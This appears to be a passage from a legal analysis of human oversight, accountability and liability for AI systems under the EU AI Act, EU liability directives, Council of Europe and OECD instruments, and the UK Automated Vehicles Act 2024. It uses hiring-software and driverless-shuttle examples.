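- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the program, or override or reverse its decisions
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*) adds that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits it cannot override. Article 14 also has a stricter rule for identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it. But the law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could cause great harm.

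Article 26 requires the chain, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The chain must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the program, and keep its logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the chain has reason to think that the program presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the program and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using the program. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments left the wording on competence and authority unchanged.

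"Authority" and "support" are the most demanding requirements in this list. A junior recruiter who needs a director's permission to reverse a rejection arguably lacks authority, and one who has ten seconds for each application arguably lacks support. An organisational chart doesn't show whether the person given the job can do it, but companies tend to point to one and assume that it is enough, according to the privacy association IAPP.

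Lawyers disagree about whether Article 14 binds deployers as well as providers. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, argues that it does, because requiring that people be able to oversee a program would be pointless if nobody had to oversee it. But Article 14 is worded as a rule about design, and it hardly needs to cover deployers when Article 26 already requires them to appoint overseers. Constantino argues more persuasively that the two duties depend on each other. If the program had no means of reversing a rejection, the deployer could plausibly say that the provider had made oversight impossible.

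Constantino also relied on Article 4, which required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support that understanding, and have not had to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems.

### When the duties begin

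Neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date, mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

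Many systems will remain exempt for longer. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. If the provider lawfully sold even one copy before that date, later copies of the same model are exempt too. For example, if the software company had sold a version of the program in 2027, the supermarket chain could buy the same version in 2029 without taking on the duties in Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

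The Commission must write guidelines on both articles, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has guidelines on Article 14. Until the standards are ready, companies have little agreed technical detail on what makes oversight "effective", a word the Act does not define.

The shuttles are mostly outside these provisions. For vehicles and some other products that have their own EU safety laws, only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them. The Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles, which could bring something like Article 14 into vehicle law. It does not have to do the same with Article 26, because the deployer's duties are separate from the design requirements. EU law might therefore require the manufacturer to provide a good control room interface without requiring the operating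 company to assign enough people to use it.

### Who pays under EU law

Articles 14 and 26 do not mention compensation. A regulator can fine a company that breaches them, but the money does not go to the person harmed. That person has to claim compensation under another law, and the EU has tried two ways of providing one.

The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even if no one was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

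A defect can be hard to prove in software that only its manufacturer understands. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A missing stop button could therefore help a claimant once Article 14 applies, even though Article 14 does not itself give a right to compensation. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

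In the fog collision, the cyclist could argue that a shuttle which reads fifty metres of visibility as ninety is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Showing that its engineers had been careful would not help the manufacturer. The manufacturer would normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but comparing the shuttle's readings with a weather station's would have revealed this one.

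The directive treats the operating company as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the shuttle, so the cyclist cannot use the directive to claim against the company for having one person watch six feeds. That claim would depend on national law. The cyclist might claim on the shuttle's motor insurance first and leave the insurer to pursue the manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant whom the supermarket's program rejected because of her sex would have to rely on discrimination law. The directive would not have helped the victims of a system like Australia's Robodebt either, where the harm began with a wrong sum of money and the deployer was the government. Constantino describes how, from 2016, Robodebt compared welfare recipients' details with their annual tax records, miscalculated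 overpayments, and issued debts to people who could not prove it wrong. A court ruled it unlawful in 2019.

The second approach, the AI Liability Directive, was a 2022 Commission proposal on fault that would have helped people who claimed that someone's carelessness with an AI system had harmed them. Claimants who can prove carelessness often struggle to show that it affected what the system did. Under the proposal, a court would have presumed this link if it was reasonably likely and the claimant had shown that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the damage.

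The proposal would also have linked oversight to compensation. This presumption could have applied, for example, if a provider failed to design a high-risk system for effective oversight, or if a deployer failed to monitor it according to the instructions. The proposal would not have covered harm from a human decision that took an AI system's advice into account. A company could therefore have made claims harder by having a person make the final decision, even if that person approved everything the system recommended.

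The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each member state's law still governs claims based on fault, so a breach of Article 26 may count as stronger evidence of carelessness in some countries than in others. The two directives would have complemented each other, because harm can come from a defective product even when nobody was careless, or from a deployer's careless use of a product that works properly.

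### What the Council of Europe and the OECD distinguish

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 8 obliges states to have adequate transparency and oversight requirements. Article 9 requires measures to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention therefore treats accountability and responsibility together, and oversight separately.

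The explanatory report to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence distinguishes oversight (Article 8) from accountability and responsibility (Article 9). Oversight includes audits, supervisory authorities, risk assessments and technical standards, so it is much broader than having a person who can stop the system. Accountability and responsibility require ways to make the people behind a system answer for harm, such as civil or criminal liability and procedures for contesting official decisions. A state that audited every welfare algorithm but gave citizens no way to challenge a wrong debt would be doing too little under Article 9, despite having done a good deal under Article 8.

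The distinction thus has some practical effect, but only a limited one, because states can choose their own measures. The convention itself does not make any company liable. The explanatory report also describes the two principles as inseparable, since people need to know how a system works before they can hold anyone to account for it. They do need that information, but an overseer does not have to provide it.

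The OECD's commentary on its AI principles associates accountability with an expectation that guides conduct and allows people to explain their decisions, and liability with adverse legal consequences. Responsibility can be ethical or legal, and can also refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Under the commentary, accountability for AI means that organisations should ensure that their systems work properly and be able to demonstrate this, for instance with documents or audits.

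This definition does not require a forum, so the supermarket chain could meet it with excellent documentation that it shows to no one. In the terms used here, the OECD describes a forward-looking responsibility and a readiness to explain. It puts human oversight under a different principle, on human rights and values. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes the OECD's concern about risks from misuse and from uses outside a system's intended purpose. The principles are not binding, so these definitions have little direct legal effect, but they may stop someone from reading a promise of "accountability" as a promise to pay.

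Constantino notes that the AI Act does not define accountability. Its preamble refers to an expert group's ethics guidelines, from which he infers that developers and deployers are responsible for keeping harmful systems off the market. This responsibility is also closer to a duty than to a relation with a forum. Yet the Act creates such relations, for example by requiring deployers to keep logs and cooperate with the authorities.

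### The UK's allocation for driverless vehicles

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* assigns the three questions more explicitly. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally, in at least some places and conditions. The government can then authorise it. The Act gives the people and companies around the vehicle different roles:

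| Role | What the Act provides | In the shuttle story |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | General responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test | Probably the manufacturer |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | General responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a user in charge | The operating company |
| User in charge | Immunity from offences arising from how the vehicle drives itself | Nobody |
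| Incident inspector | Power to investigate causes, but not to determine blame or liability | A civil servant |

Every authorised vehicle must have a self-driving entity at all times. The entity and the operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. These conditions make it harder for a manufacturer to assign responsibility for its vehicles to a shell company.

The Act also makes the minister a forum that can require either company to hand over information or to arrange for a particular employee to answer questions. In most criminal proceedings, prosecutors cannot use the answers against that employee.

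Under the Act, a vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence if a person were in control. Officials applying this test must assume that they can prove nothing about that hypothetical person's state of mind. The minister can order the self-driving entity to make changes, fine it, or suspend the authorisation, without showing that it was careless. If the only cause appears to be the operator's breach of the requirements placed on it, the minister cannot order changes or fine the entity, but can still suspend the authorisation.

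Both companies could face action over the fog collision. If hitting the cyclist amounted to an infraction, the manufacturer could not blame it entirely on the control room's staffing, because its own software had misread the fog. The company running the control room might separately have broken its licensing requirements by giving one person six feeds to watch. The minister could also order either company to compensate the cyclist, who could recover the money as a debt.

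According to official notes on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the regulated companies will "assume liability for the way that an automated vehicle drives". This is true of regulatory penalties but a little misleading about compensation. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a vehicle that was driving itself pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from whoever was legally at fault.

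### When the person in the car is immune

A user in charge is someone who sits in an authorised vehicle and could take control but is not controlling it. If the vehicle speeds or hits someone while driving itself, the user in charge commits no offence. They remain responsible for drivers' other legal duties, such as having the right qualifications, and commit an offence if they use a vehicle that is obviously in a dangerous state.

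The immunity ends if the vehicle signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The signal must be noticeable to anyone who might legally be in charge, including disabled people, and must leave enough time to prepare. If the user does not respond, the vehicle must still deal with the situation safely, and the user stays immune if the offence results from the vehicle's failure to do so. Under the Act, someone who has just taken over is also not guilty if the vehicle had already caused the danger, unless their driving falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances.

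These rules would protect a user whose car gave them a fraction of a second to react. They would not have protected the Uber operator in Arizona, because the Act's immunity is for people in authorised vehicles who are not expected to watch the road, and a test driver's job is to watch it. This limit is reasonable, but it excludes people whom companies pay to watch the road for hours in case something goes wrong.

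The user must also prove their own immunity in court, by showing that they were in charge but not in control and, normally, that no request to take over had expired. The best evidence is likely to be in records held by the manufacturer, which might prefer the user to take the blame. Regulations can require companies to share data with public authorities and insurers. The Act does not specifically mention sharing it with the accused user, so the regulations should provide for that too.

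### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The inspectors' main purpose is to identify, understand and reduce the risks of driverless vehicles. They can investigate what caused an incident, but not who was at fault or liable. After the fog collision, they could recommend changes to the software and the control room without deciding whether the supervisor had been negligent.

Separating causes from blame is harder in the written report. The inspector may include a finding from which readers could infer blame, as long as the report gives no opinion on who is to blame. This is a good compromise, because an inspector who had to leave out every embarrassing fact could not explain much. But a newspaper could easily present a finding such as "the supervisor was helping a passenger" as an accusation.

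During an investigation, refusing to give an inspector information without a reasonable excuse is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. An inspector can interview a witness before the police do. Regulations determine whether courts may later use the report or the witness's evidence. If they allow this too freely, engineers may tell inspectors as little as they can.

### What remains open in the British Act

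All the provisions described here are in the Act's first 73 sections, and only two of those sections were in force on 12 June 2026. Both took effect on 1 January 2026 and extend existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. The law firm Shoosmiths objects that the Act is "light on detail" and needs many further regulations before it is clear who is liable for what. Those regulations will also determine how long a user has to take over and what an operator must do to detect problems, so it is too early to say how fairly the Act will work.

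On paper, the law does much to avoid blaming people who had no control. It moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the seat to a company that can change the software. The most serious new offences for the regulated companies concern information, which people do control. An engineer who destroyed fog test results to keep them from the regulator could face up to 14 years in prison if the hidden danger later led to a serious injury.

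A company that disclosed everything honestly would not commit these offences even if its vehicle killed someone. It could still face fines, suspension or prosecution under older laws.

Regulations may also require each company to nominate an individual responsible for its safety information. If the company fails to provide the information or gets it wrong, that person can be guilty too. The nominee must agree to the role, and has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. But a company could nominate a middle manager who signs the reports and has little power over what goes into them. Senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the company's offence or connived in it, so the nominee could be easier to convict despite having less influence.

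The immunity does not cover the shuttle supervisor, who is not in the vehicle. The supervisor may not need it, since someone who cannot steer is probably not a driver, and the Act gives the company the duty to detect problems. But the Act does not prevent the company from dismissing the supervisor after the collision. If the staffing broke the licensing rules, the minister could order the company to stop having one person watch six shuttles.
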